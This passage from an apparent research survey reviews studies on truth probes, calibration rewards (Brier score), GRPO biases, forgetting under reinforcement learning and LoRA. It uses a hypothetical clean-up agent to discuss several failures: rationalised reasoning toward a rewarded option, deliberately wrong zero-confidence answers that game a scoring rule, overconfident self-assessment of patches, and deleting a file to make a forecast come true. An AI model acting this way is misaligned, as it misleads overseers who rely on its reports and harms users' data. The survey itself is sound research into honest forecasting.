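Sturgeon and colleagues offer two further replies. The direction that separates claims a historical figure would accept from false claims the figure would reject was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the probe was not just detecting what the character would say. The probe's score for a statement also predicted whether the model would defend it. The model defended statements scoring one standard deviation below the average about 7% of the time, and those one standard deviation above 27% of the time. This link held when they used the change in a statement's score during training, which removes the effect of its initial plausibility, but it is weak, with a correlation of 0.21.

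*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) provides the best evidence that probes read something that affects the model's behaviour. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that models could identify as wrong. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", yet give her birthplace correctly in a separate conversation. When the models continued writing after such an answer, they retracted it at most 26% of the time. Truth probes were poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but they predicted well which answers a model would retract. Steering the activations towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and steering them the other way reduced retractions to nearly zero.

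Yang and Jia conclude that the probes read a momentary belief, which can differ from the model's stored knowledge and causally affects what the model does next. This makes it harder to say what the shopping assistants believed. Separate multiple-choice questions show what a model can work out when asked, but its momentary belief during the sales pitch may differ. A clean-up agent could answer "yes" when a monitor asks whether a folder holds customer records, and still treat the folder as safe just after writing "no data will be lost".

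*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) offers a more practical definition of a model's default belief: what it consistently says as a helpful assistant when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers check this by sampling five answers. The definition works for role-play because the role can be removed. Training for reward builds the incentive into the weights, so the nearest substitute for the default belief is the reference model's answer.

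### Rewarding truthfulness directly

A reward can also favour accurate reports. Wei, Yang and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2026) used GRPO to train models to answer factual questions, and scored a correct answer +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a model's answer is correct with probability q, its average score for answering is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only when q is above one half. Under a two-way reward that also scores "I don't know" as −1, guessing is never worse than abstaining.

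The averages over four sets of questions, without access to documents, were:

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
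| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The three-way reward replaced some of Llama's wrong answers with admissions of ignorance. The share of correct answers also fell by about one percentage point, so the reward did not give Llama new knowledge. The drop was small because the model could already partly distinguish the questions it would get wrong. Before training, taking a majority vote over more samples had also reduced the errors. When the models could consult retrieved documents, however, Llama's accuracy rose from 37.7 to 44.4%.

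For the clean-up agent, a reward of this kind would compare each forecast with the state of the disk after the command. It would miss silent deletions and also reward lucky guesses. An agent that forecast "no loss" without opening the folder would get the full reward whenever the folder happened to be harmless. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) makes the same criticism of rewards based on the truth, and instead bases the reward on what the agent's gathered evidence supports. Under that rule, the agent would have to look inside the folder before it could get any reward for forecasting "no loss". The developer would have to know how much each piece of evidence should count, which is straightforward in a designed game but much harder on a company's server.

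## Reasoning and stated confidence under reward

An agent that reasons in text before it acts writes down many predictions. The clean-up agent might write that a folder's name suggests duplicates, that duplicates are safe to delete, and that the command is therefore harmless. Since GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, a reward for the final command trains these sentences too.

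Such a reward favours some ways of reasoning over others, even if nobody scores the reasoning. Suppose the agent searches the folder for customer files in half of its attempts and judges the folder by its name in the other half. It runs the command 40% of the time after searching and 90% of the time after judging by name. If running the command earns a reward of 1 and not running it earns 0, the average reward is 0.65. Searching earns 0.25 less than this on average, and judging by name earns 0.25 more. Training therefore makes searches rarer, and the agent bases its forecasts on less evidence.

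### Reasoning towards a trained preference

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used LoRA adapters to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer one kind of answer, then told it to follow the opposite principle, in five settings. In one, the reward favoured complying with harmful requests, and the later instructions asked the model to avoid harm. The other four settings covered two choices, one between a safe and a risky option and the other between an immediate payoff and a larger delayed one, with a separate model trained towards each option. In these four, the score depended only on which option the model recommended and whether it used the correct format.

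Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the opposing principles less and less, and in their reasoning they increasingly distorted those principles to support the trained option. One model, told to favour long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff partly because "I may not even need it in a year". The prompt asked the models to say which answer they thought was right before they worked through the principles, which encourages rationalisation. Under a stricter prompt that omitted this step, the models complied more on average, but compliance still fell during training in most settings.

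A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated by the desired conclusion), and the average rating rose during training. To check these ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 examples from one setting. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When ratings were grouped into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80.

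This evidence comes from one small model, with one run per experiment and a judge that the researchers checked in only one setting. They also rewarded the model directly for the tendency that the later instructions opposed. A company that rewards the clean-up agent for running the command does something similar, but a reward that also penalised lost records would conflict less with the rule.

The ratings cannot show whether the models' expectations had changed. Howe and Carroll note that a model might sincerely hold its distorted conclusions, or might write reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer. If the clean-up agent sincerely held a distorted conclusion, that would be a failure of insulation of content. If it wrote such unrepresentative reasoning while still predicting the loss internally, that would be a failure of insulation of use.

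Sometimes a model has partly made its choice before it writes the argument for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one answer. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes on its activations predicted better than chance whether it would switch to the hinted answer and then justify it without mentioning the hint. The bias came from the prompt, not from a reward, and the researchers did not test whether the features the probes use cause the switch. Still, a similar probe might show, before the clean-up agent has written a forecast, that it is about to run the command.

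### Calibration and the Brier score

A stated probability is easier to check than an argument. If the agent writes "10% risk of loss" beside many commands, about 10% of those commands should destroy records. A forecaster whose probabilities match the actual frequencies is *calibrated*. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a researcher sorts the forecasts into bins by probability, takes the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it.

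Coding agents have been poorly calibrated about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review finished patches for 100 programming tasks, each written by the same model that reviewed it, and estimate the chance that each patch was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average but succeeded on 35% of tasks, Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%. The estimates also barely distinguished good patches from bad ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, so lowering every estimate would correct the average without helping to identify the bad patches.

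Kaddour and colleagues did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that reward caused the overconfidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, using a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found that the effect depended on the tool. For agents that search the web, training for correct answers raised the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.901 to 0.948 on one dataset. For agents that run code to solve contest mathematics, that average fell from 0.915 to 0.868. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools, since search returns noisy text while code returns a definite result, but the tasks and training recipes also differed.

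A developer can instead reward the stated probability for being accurate. Let q be the stated probability of a loss, and let a be 1 if the loss happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the penalty (q − a)². If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the expected penalty is smallest when q = p. For a command with a 10% risk, a forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09, a forecast of 0% has 0.10, and a forecast of 50% has 0.25. A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecast does better on average than the true probability. Absolute error, |q − a|, is not proper. For the same command, the honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.18, while the falsely certain forecast of 0% has only 0.10.

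The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. If half of the folders have no risk and the other half have a 20% risk, an agent that always says "10%" is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between folders. Its average penalty is 0.09, while an agent that states each folder's true risk averages 0.08.

The Brier score depends on what happened to the disk, so on average it moves the forecast towards the true frequency, whereas a reward for running the command is the same whether the forecast is true or false.

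### When GRPO distorts a proper score

This pull can still fail if the training method changes the score. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance outcomes, using another proper scoring rule as the reward, the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO pushed the forecasts to 99% or 1%, the highest and lowest available values, depending only on whether the true probability was above or below one half. The calibration error was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for two other reinforcement learning methods, PPO and RLOO.

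They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. The calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other methods. Yes-or-no predictions were about equally accurate with every method, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed GRPO's poor calibration.

The cause is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a past clean-up had a 10% risk of destroying records, and eight forecasts are scored against the same recorded result, four saying 10% and four saying 1%. The 1% forecasts score 0.095 higher if the clean-up destroyed nothing, and the 10% forecasts score 2.30 higher if it destroyed records. On average, the 10% forecasts score about 0.14 higher. After the division, however, the better four forecasts always get +1 and the worse four get −1, whatever the size of the gap.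 The 1% forecasts get +1 nine times out of ten, so training favours them.

Bereket and Leskovec fixed this by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The change brought the calibration error down to the level of the other methods in both experiments. They calculated a similar bias for the Brier score, although they did not train a model with it.

### Rewarding answers and confidence together

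Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and its confidence q that the answer was correct. The reward was

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is now 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being correct and the model states q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance.

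Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose supporting paragraphs were sometimes missing, and also tested it on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, with a second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
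| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness reduced the calibration error on the training task, probably because the model's accuracy rose towards its high confidence, but increased the error on other tasks. Asking the model trained this way to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the error on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the Brier term rather than the extra reasoning. Calibration transferred only partly to new tasks, where the error was still large, at 0.21.

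The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier term alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. When Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, 2026).

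They also worked out how heavily a developer can weight the Brier term. With a weight of k, the expected reward for honestly reporting a confidence of p is p − kp(1 − p). At k = 2 this is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better on hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Weights up to 1 never create this incentive. On one dataset, a weight of 2 cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy collapsed completely on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another.

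Later methods adjust this combination. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when the model states zero confidence. Xuan and colleagues' reward gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a Brier-based reward and also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

### Two rewards, one set of weights

Damani and colleagues trained the same weights to produce both answers and confidence, and calibration improved with little loss of accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger loss on some tasks. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% with the combined reward for correctness and calibration, and 40.0% with the reward for correctness alone. Averaged over five benchmarks, the difference was about one percentage point.

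Ma and colleagues argue that the two aims conflict when a model is overconfident. Correct responses tend to be the more confident ones, so an update that makes them more probable raises average confidence when it should fall. Their derivation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, but the same update also raises that accuracy. The conflict may therefore be less general than they suggest.

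Their method splits each response at a marker. The reasoning and answer before the marker get an advantage based on correctness, and the confidence after it gets one based only on how close it is to the observed success rate. They measure closeness by absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule for a single result because it pulls confidence towards 0 or 1. Part of their target is the average success of the whole group, which reduces this pull. The method reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the split.

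The split gives the reasoning tokens and the stated confidence separate rewards, but they still share weights. An update on the reasoning tokens can therefore change the stated confidence if their gradients have a nonzero inner product. The confidence can stay calibrated because it has its own training signal, which corrects such changes while training continues.

The clean-up agent's forecast is a harder case, because forecasting low risk lets the agent earn the reward for acting. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses forecasters with a stake in the decision their forecasts inform. For example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. A forecaster with such a stake can gain more from a false forecast than from an honest one, even under a proper scoring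 rule.

Suppose the clean-up agent may run the command only if it forecasts a risk of at most 5%, and running the command earns a reward of 1. If the true risk is 10%, lowering the forecast to 5% adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier penalty. The developer would have to multiply the Brier term by more than 400 for the honest forecast to earn a higher expected reward. For a 30% risk, a factor just above 16 is enough. As the true risk approaches the 5% threshold, the required factor grows without limit.

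Boutilier offsets the forecaster's stake with a payment, so that the total is again a proper score. This requires knowing the stake, and a developer knows the stake created by the reward in the training code. Crediting the forecast's tokens only for accuracy, as Ma and colleagues do with stated confidence, would remove the stake more directly. But the reasoning before the forecast would still earn the reward for the command, so the agent could learn to skip the search for customer files. Its forecast might then be calibrated but uninformative, like that of the agent that says "10%" for every folder.

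Scoring the forecast also requires a result, and if the agent stops before running the command, the developer never learns whether it would have destroyed records. An agent that does run the command can influence the result its score depends on. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world when their predictions affect what happens. An agent with access to the disk could likewise get a perfect Brier score by forecasting a loss with certainty and then deleting a customer's file. A developer could avoid both problems by running each proposed command on a copy of the disk that the agent cannot alter and scoring the forecast against what happens there.

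## How much earlier knowledge reinforcement learning removes

Protecting the clean-up agent's predictions takes effort and may slow its learning, so a developer needs to know how much knowledge an unprotected network loses. Most researchers measure *forgetting*, the drop in a model's scores on older tasks after training on a new one. Reinforcement learning usually causes little forgetting, and much less than supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

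### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, the latter with a reward for success and no KL anchor. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Because a method that learns more may also forget more, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the two methods at equal performance on the new task. As performance on the new task rose, scores on the other tasks hardly changed under GRPO but fell under supervised fine-tuning. They fell most sharply in the models trained on mathematics, where even small gains came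 with large losses.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the changes in percentage points were:

| Trained on | Supervised fine-tuning: gain / loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain / loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
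| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. These GRPO runs used a KL anchor, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

Like the small-world experiments, these results are reassuring only about knowledge that does not affect the reward. The benchmarks did not test forecasts that earn reward or the models' predictions of the effects of their own actions.

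### Why sampling from the policy keeps the change small

Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the best predictor of forgetting across training methods was the KL divergence of the trained model from the original, measured on prompts from the new task. They established this mainly with a small image classifier that had learned to recognise clothes and digits. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, then measured how well it still recognised clothes. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the classifier's weights had moved did much worse, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language models, the divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

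Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it reweights attempts that the model already makes. Suppose an agent completes a task by method A in 30% of its attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. Keeping only the successes gives A 75% and B 25%. Let p be the original policy, S the set of successful attempts, p(S) their total probability, and p_S the original policy restricted to them. For any policy q that always succeeds,

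KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) + log(1/p(S))

The last term is the same for every such q, so the closest always-successful policy is p_S, with a divergence of log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92. A demonstrator who always uses method B has a divergence of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30, and supervised fine-tuning on that demonstrator's examples moves the agent toward that policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest successful policy. Real networks can deviate from this result. For example, Li and colleagues' unanchored networks did not keep the reference model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded tokens.

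Experiments support the explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. The two that sampled answers from the current policy caused little forgetting, while the two that used fixed answers caused more. Each pair included one method that learned only from correct answers and one that also learned from mistakes, so learning from mistakes does not explain the difference. For the image classifier, they calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

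Chen and colleagues also attribute the reduced forgetting to sampling. They found that supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting if they sampled new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data. When they sampled only once, before training, a small Llama model trained on its own correct answers to knowledge questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Those answers came from p_S, the successful policy closest to the initial model, so even with a target that close, training on a finite set of examples may not keep the model near it.

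Training on correct examples can also cause forgetting through their style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, a 2026 analysis of a simple classifier, shows that fitting arbitrary preferences among equally correct answers can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting in simulations by Chen and colleagues when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

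### Divergence on the new task can mislead

Across their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which means a linear fit would explain about a quarter of the variation. GRPO on arithmetic puzzles moved the small Llama model by 70.6 on their KL measure without any loss on other tasks. A small Qwen model trained on its own answers to knowledge questions moved by only 3.0 but lost 14 points. Divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, but a developer who relied on this measure alone would have expected the Llama model to forget more.

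Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, explain why the number can mislead. Performance on an old task depends on how the model's behaviour changes on that task, and they prove that

|change in average reward| ≤ B √(H D / 2)

where B is the range of the old task's reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With B = 1 and H = 100, keeping D below 0.0002 limits the loss to 0.1. The usual KL anchor measures divergence on the new task instead, which is a good substitute only if the two tasks are similar.

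They also argue that earlier tests understated forgetting because the benchmarks were older than the models, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. When they trained vision-language models on five recent, less familiar tasks in sequence, the models forgot substantially under ordinary reinforcement learning. The anchor did not prevent this, and it slowed the learning of new tasks. An anchor computed on clean-up episodes likewise guarantees nothing about the agent's predictions for other tasks, such as database migrations.

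### Few visible changes in the weights

Reinforcement learning might preserve knowledge by leaving most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96.0% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. When they repeated the training with those weights frozen, they got almost the same model. They attribute the small number of changed weights mainly to training on text that was already likely under the policy. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left 91% of its weights unchanged.

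Rounding causes much of this sparsity. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical learning rate, which roughly sets the size of one step, is 0.000003, so the weight would have to move in the same direction for about 26 steps before the stored value changed. Training programs often keep a more precise 32-bit copy, where small steps add up. In a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that over 99% of the weights in that copy changed. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in 32 bits and got the same performance with no sparsity. Even in 16 bits, the share of unchanged weights varies. *The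 Path Not Taken* (2025), using a test designed for bfloat16, puts it at 36 to 92%.

Rounding does not explain why some weights move more than others. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, relate this to the *Fisher information* of each weight θᵢ,

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(y | x)/∂θᵢ)²]

where the average is over prompts x and the model's own responses y. It measures how sensitive the probabilities of those responses are to the weight. They prove that the expected gradient for the weight is at most √Fᵢ times a factor that, in reinforcement learning, depends on how much the reward varies between responses to the same prompt. In a small Qwen model, training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher information achieved 85% of the improvement in mathematics that full training did.

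These results don't show that the world model is stored in the unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every layer and weight matrix, so the computation that predicts a server reply almost certainly passes through changed weights. In the earlier three-weight example, training changed the predicted reply through the shared weight, although it never altered the weight that affects only that prediction. The Fisher result suggests that weights move little when they have little influence on the model's responses to the training prompts, so a prediction that guides the agent's choices on those prompts is unlikely to depend on such weights alone.

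### Losses behind a stable average

A model can forget some questions while its average score rises. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separate the two effects by recording each question's best success rate so far:

net gain = (best so far − initial) − (best so far − current)

averaged over questions. The first bracket is what the model gained at some point, and the second is what it has since lost. In one of their programming experiments, a net gain of 29.4 percentage points consisted of a gain of 41.8 and a loss of 12.4.

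That experiment tested whether the order of training causes the loss. The researchers saved successful answers from a GRPO run, then used supervised learning to train fresh copies of the model on them, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order led to larger losses than shuffling in all six combinations of model and subject. Shuffling reduced the loss in the programming experiment to 4.3 points.

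Order matters because the questions GRPO learns from change as the model improves. If every attempt at a question succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the question has no effect on the update. An agent that always recognises customer records in database backups would get no further training on them, while training on other folders could weaken the skill. It would learn from backups again only after some of its attempts failed.

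Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, looked for such losses in agents that act over several steps. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and saved 100 checkpoints, or intermediate versions. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553, or 62% more, had each been solved by at least three checkpoints. The checkpoints together solved more than the best single checkpoint in all five kinds of task they tried, including shopping and household simulations.

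The 62% overstates what the agent lost. If the agent had an independent 5% chance of solving a question at each of a hundred checkpoints, it would have an 88% chance of solving it at least three times, even though no checkpoint could answer it reliably. Comparisons between individual versions give smaller numbers. When Bian and colleagues used old checkpoints as teachers for a larger agent, the improved agent still missed 78 of 2,000 questions that one earlier checkpoint had solved. During this extra training, it regained 60 questions but lost 45 others.

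Average scores for agents look much better. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, trained a seven-billion-parameter agent on simulated household tasks and then on online shopping, or in the opposite order:

| Second stage of training | Household success after shopping (74.4% before) | Shopping success after household tasks (64.3% before) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.3% | 29.4% |
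| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 70.3% | 58.7% |

These results are compatible with those of Bian and colleagues, because an agent can lose the ability to do some tasks and gain as many others without changing its average. A developer who tests the clean-up agent's forecasts should therefore compare them case by case, since overall accuracy could stay stable even if the agent no longer recognises one type of customer file.

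### When the environment contradicts pretraining

Retaining knowledge helps only while that knowledge is true. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied agents whose usual tool may have stopped working. In their text game, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In a changed world it never does, and a hammer works instead. If the chance of a changed world is ν, then after k failures with the key it is

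ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

With ν = 5%, the probability rises to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt, the hammer is the better choice once this probability exceeds 44%, so an ideal agent tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The researchers pretrained small networks on nine million games by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with this probability. The networks learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%, which are further from the probabilities but closer to the best decisions. The networks' beliefs may not have changed, because the researchers measured choices, and reinforcement learning rewards whichever choice is more likely to win.

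However, none of 90 runs learned to use the hammer when the pretraining games showed it in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures. The networks kept earning rewards with the key, and reinforcement learning reduced the small probability they had given the hammer by a quarter to a half.

Whether a run learned to switch depended on how many groups of attempts contained a success with the hammer. If an attempt has probability w of switching and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − w)ᴺ. Adding up this probability over all the groups gives the expected number of groups with a success, which researchers can calculate before training. Runs had an even chance of learning to switch when this number was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had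 learned before.

The clean-up agent would face this problem if a software update made a command delete files that it used to archive. Suppose the agent succeeds by making a backup first in 1 of every 2,000 attempts. With groups of eight, it would need about 8,800 groups to reach 35 expected successes. The threshold of 35 applies only to this game and training recipe, with networks of about ten million parameters, and the threshold for a real agent could be very different. Measures that preserve old behaviour can raise the threshold. In the game, runs with a strong KL anchor needed about one and a half times as many successful groups, and runs with a lower learning rate needed two to three times as many.

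Freezing the predictor would prevent this kind of correction. Suppose changed locks become more common, so that ν rises from 5% to 30%. A single failure should then raise the probability of a changed lock to 68%, and the agent should switch at once. A predictor with frozen weights would still give 21%, which favors the key. It could revise its estimate during an episode, but would start the next one from 5% again unless someone gave it a record of what had happened. Its predictions would be wrong even though they satisfied insulation of content. Correcting them requires a training signal from what happens in the environment, separate from the reward.

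## Restricting which weights the agent's training may change

If training for reward cannot change a weight, it cannot change what that weight contributes to a prediction. Developers can freeze whole layers, train small additions to frozen weights, penalize changes to important weights, or block the training signal partway through the network. But a prediction depends on every weight between the text and the output, so protecting only some of them may do little to preserve the prediction.

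### Freezing layers

A developer freezes a layer by leaving its weights out of the update, but the layer's output can still change because it also depends on the layer's input. Suppose the clean-up agent's network has 32 layers. If the developer freezes everything through layer 20, the activations at that layer are the same as before training for any given text, so a probe fitted there doesn't need refitting. If the developer freezes only the last 12 layers, those layers receive altered activations from the earlier ones, so the agent's predictions can still change.

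Freezing the early layers protects information only up to layer 20. The layers above can still learn to turn an accurate representation of a data loss into the forecast "no data will be lost". Freezing also protects this information only for a given text, and training changes what the agent writes. If the agent stops listing a folder's contents, the frozen layers have no text from which to detect the customer files.

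Which weights the developer freezes can matter more than how many. In the earlier three-weight example, u affected only the command, v affected only the predicted reply "0 records lost", and s affected both. Training all three until the command was 99% probable also raised the predicted probability of that reply from 0.50 to 0.91. If s is frozen, u rises to 4.6 instead and the reply's probability stays at 0.50. If u and v are frozen, s has to rise to 4.6 and the reply's probability reaches 0.99, so freezing these two weights changes the prediction more than freezing none. The right weight to freeze is easy to identify in this example, but in a large network many weights probably affect both the command and the prediction.

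In supervised training, a developer may have to freeze nearly all of a model's weights to reduce forgetting. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT, a small language model, on four tasks in sequence. With 86.5% or 93.0% of the weights frozen, the model forgot earlier tasks about as much as it did with none frozen. Forgetting dropped markedly only when more than about 95% of the weights were frozen.

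### Adapters on frozen weights

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes all the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The AI company Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives the formula

W′ = W + γBA

where W is a frozen weight matrix, γ is a constant, and B and A are two thin matrices that together form the adapter. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. An adapter of rank 8 has an A with 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and a B with 4,096 rows of 8 numbers. Training therefore adjusts 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many.

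For an input x, the layer now computes

W′x = Wx + γB(Ax)

Ax is a list of eight numbers, each measuring how far x points in the direction of one row of A. If the columns of B are independent, the correction is zero only when all eight numbers are zero, so the adapter changes the layer's output for nearly every input. The change may be slight for an input in a random direction, because eight directions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.2% of the input's squared length. But training determines the eight directions. If the text of every clean-up task produces inputs with a large component along one of them, the correction can be large in every clean-up episode, and the result is passed on to all later layers.

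An adapter protects the saved checkpoint, because deleting B and A restores the original network exactly and the developer can always get forecasts from that network. The adapter doesn't protect the running agent's forecasts, because the agent computes both its forecasts and its commands with W′. Howe and Carroll trained only adapters, and their models' reasoning still shifted towards the rewarded option.

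### How few numbers reinforcement learning needs

Reinforcement learning performs almost as well when it trains only adapters. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. With a suitable learning rate, even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight. In supervised training, however, low-rank adapters did worse than full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

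They attribute this to how little information a reward carries. A supervised example provides information with every token, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about three million parameters, more than enough to store them.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their adapter combines directions from the original weight matrix using fixed random matrices, and they train only a short list of numbers that many layers can share. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems, while supervised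 training reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

The size of the gain on this test is uncertain, because Morris and colleagues also list an untrained score of 88.2% for the same model, taken from earlier work. The gain is clearer in their averages over six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder. The untrained model averaged 40.3%. Training just 13 numbers raised this to 50.1%, training 196 raised it to 53.2%, and training all the weights raised it to 55.2%. *Tina*, a family of reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, also used adapters for reinforcement learning and was competitive with other reinforcement-learning models built on the same base.

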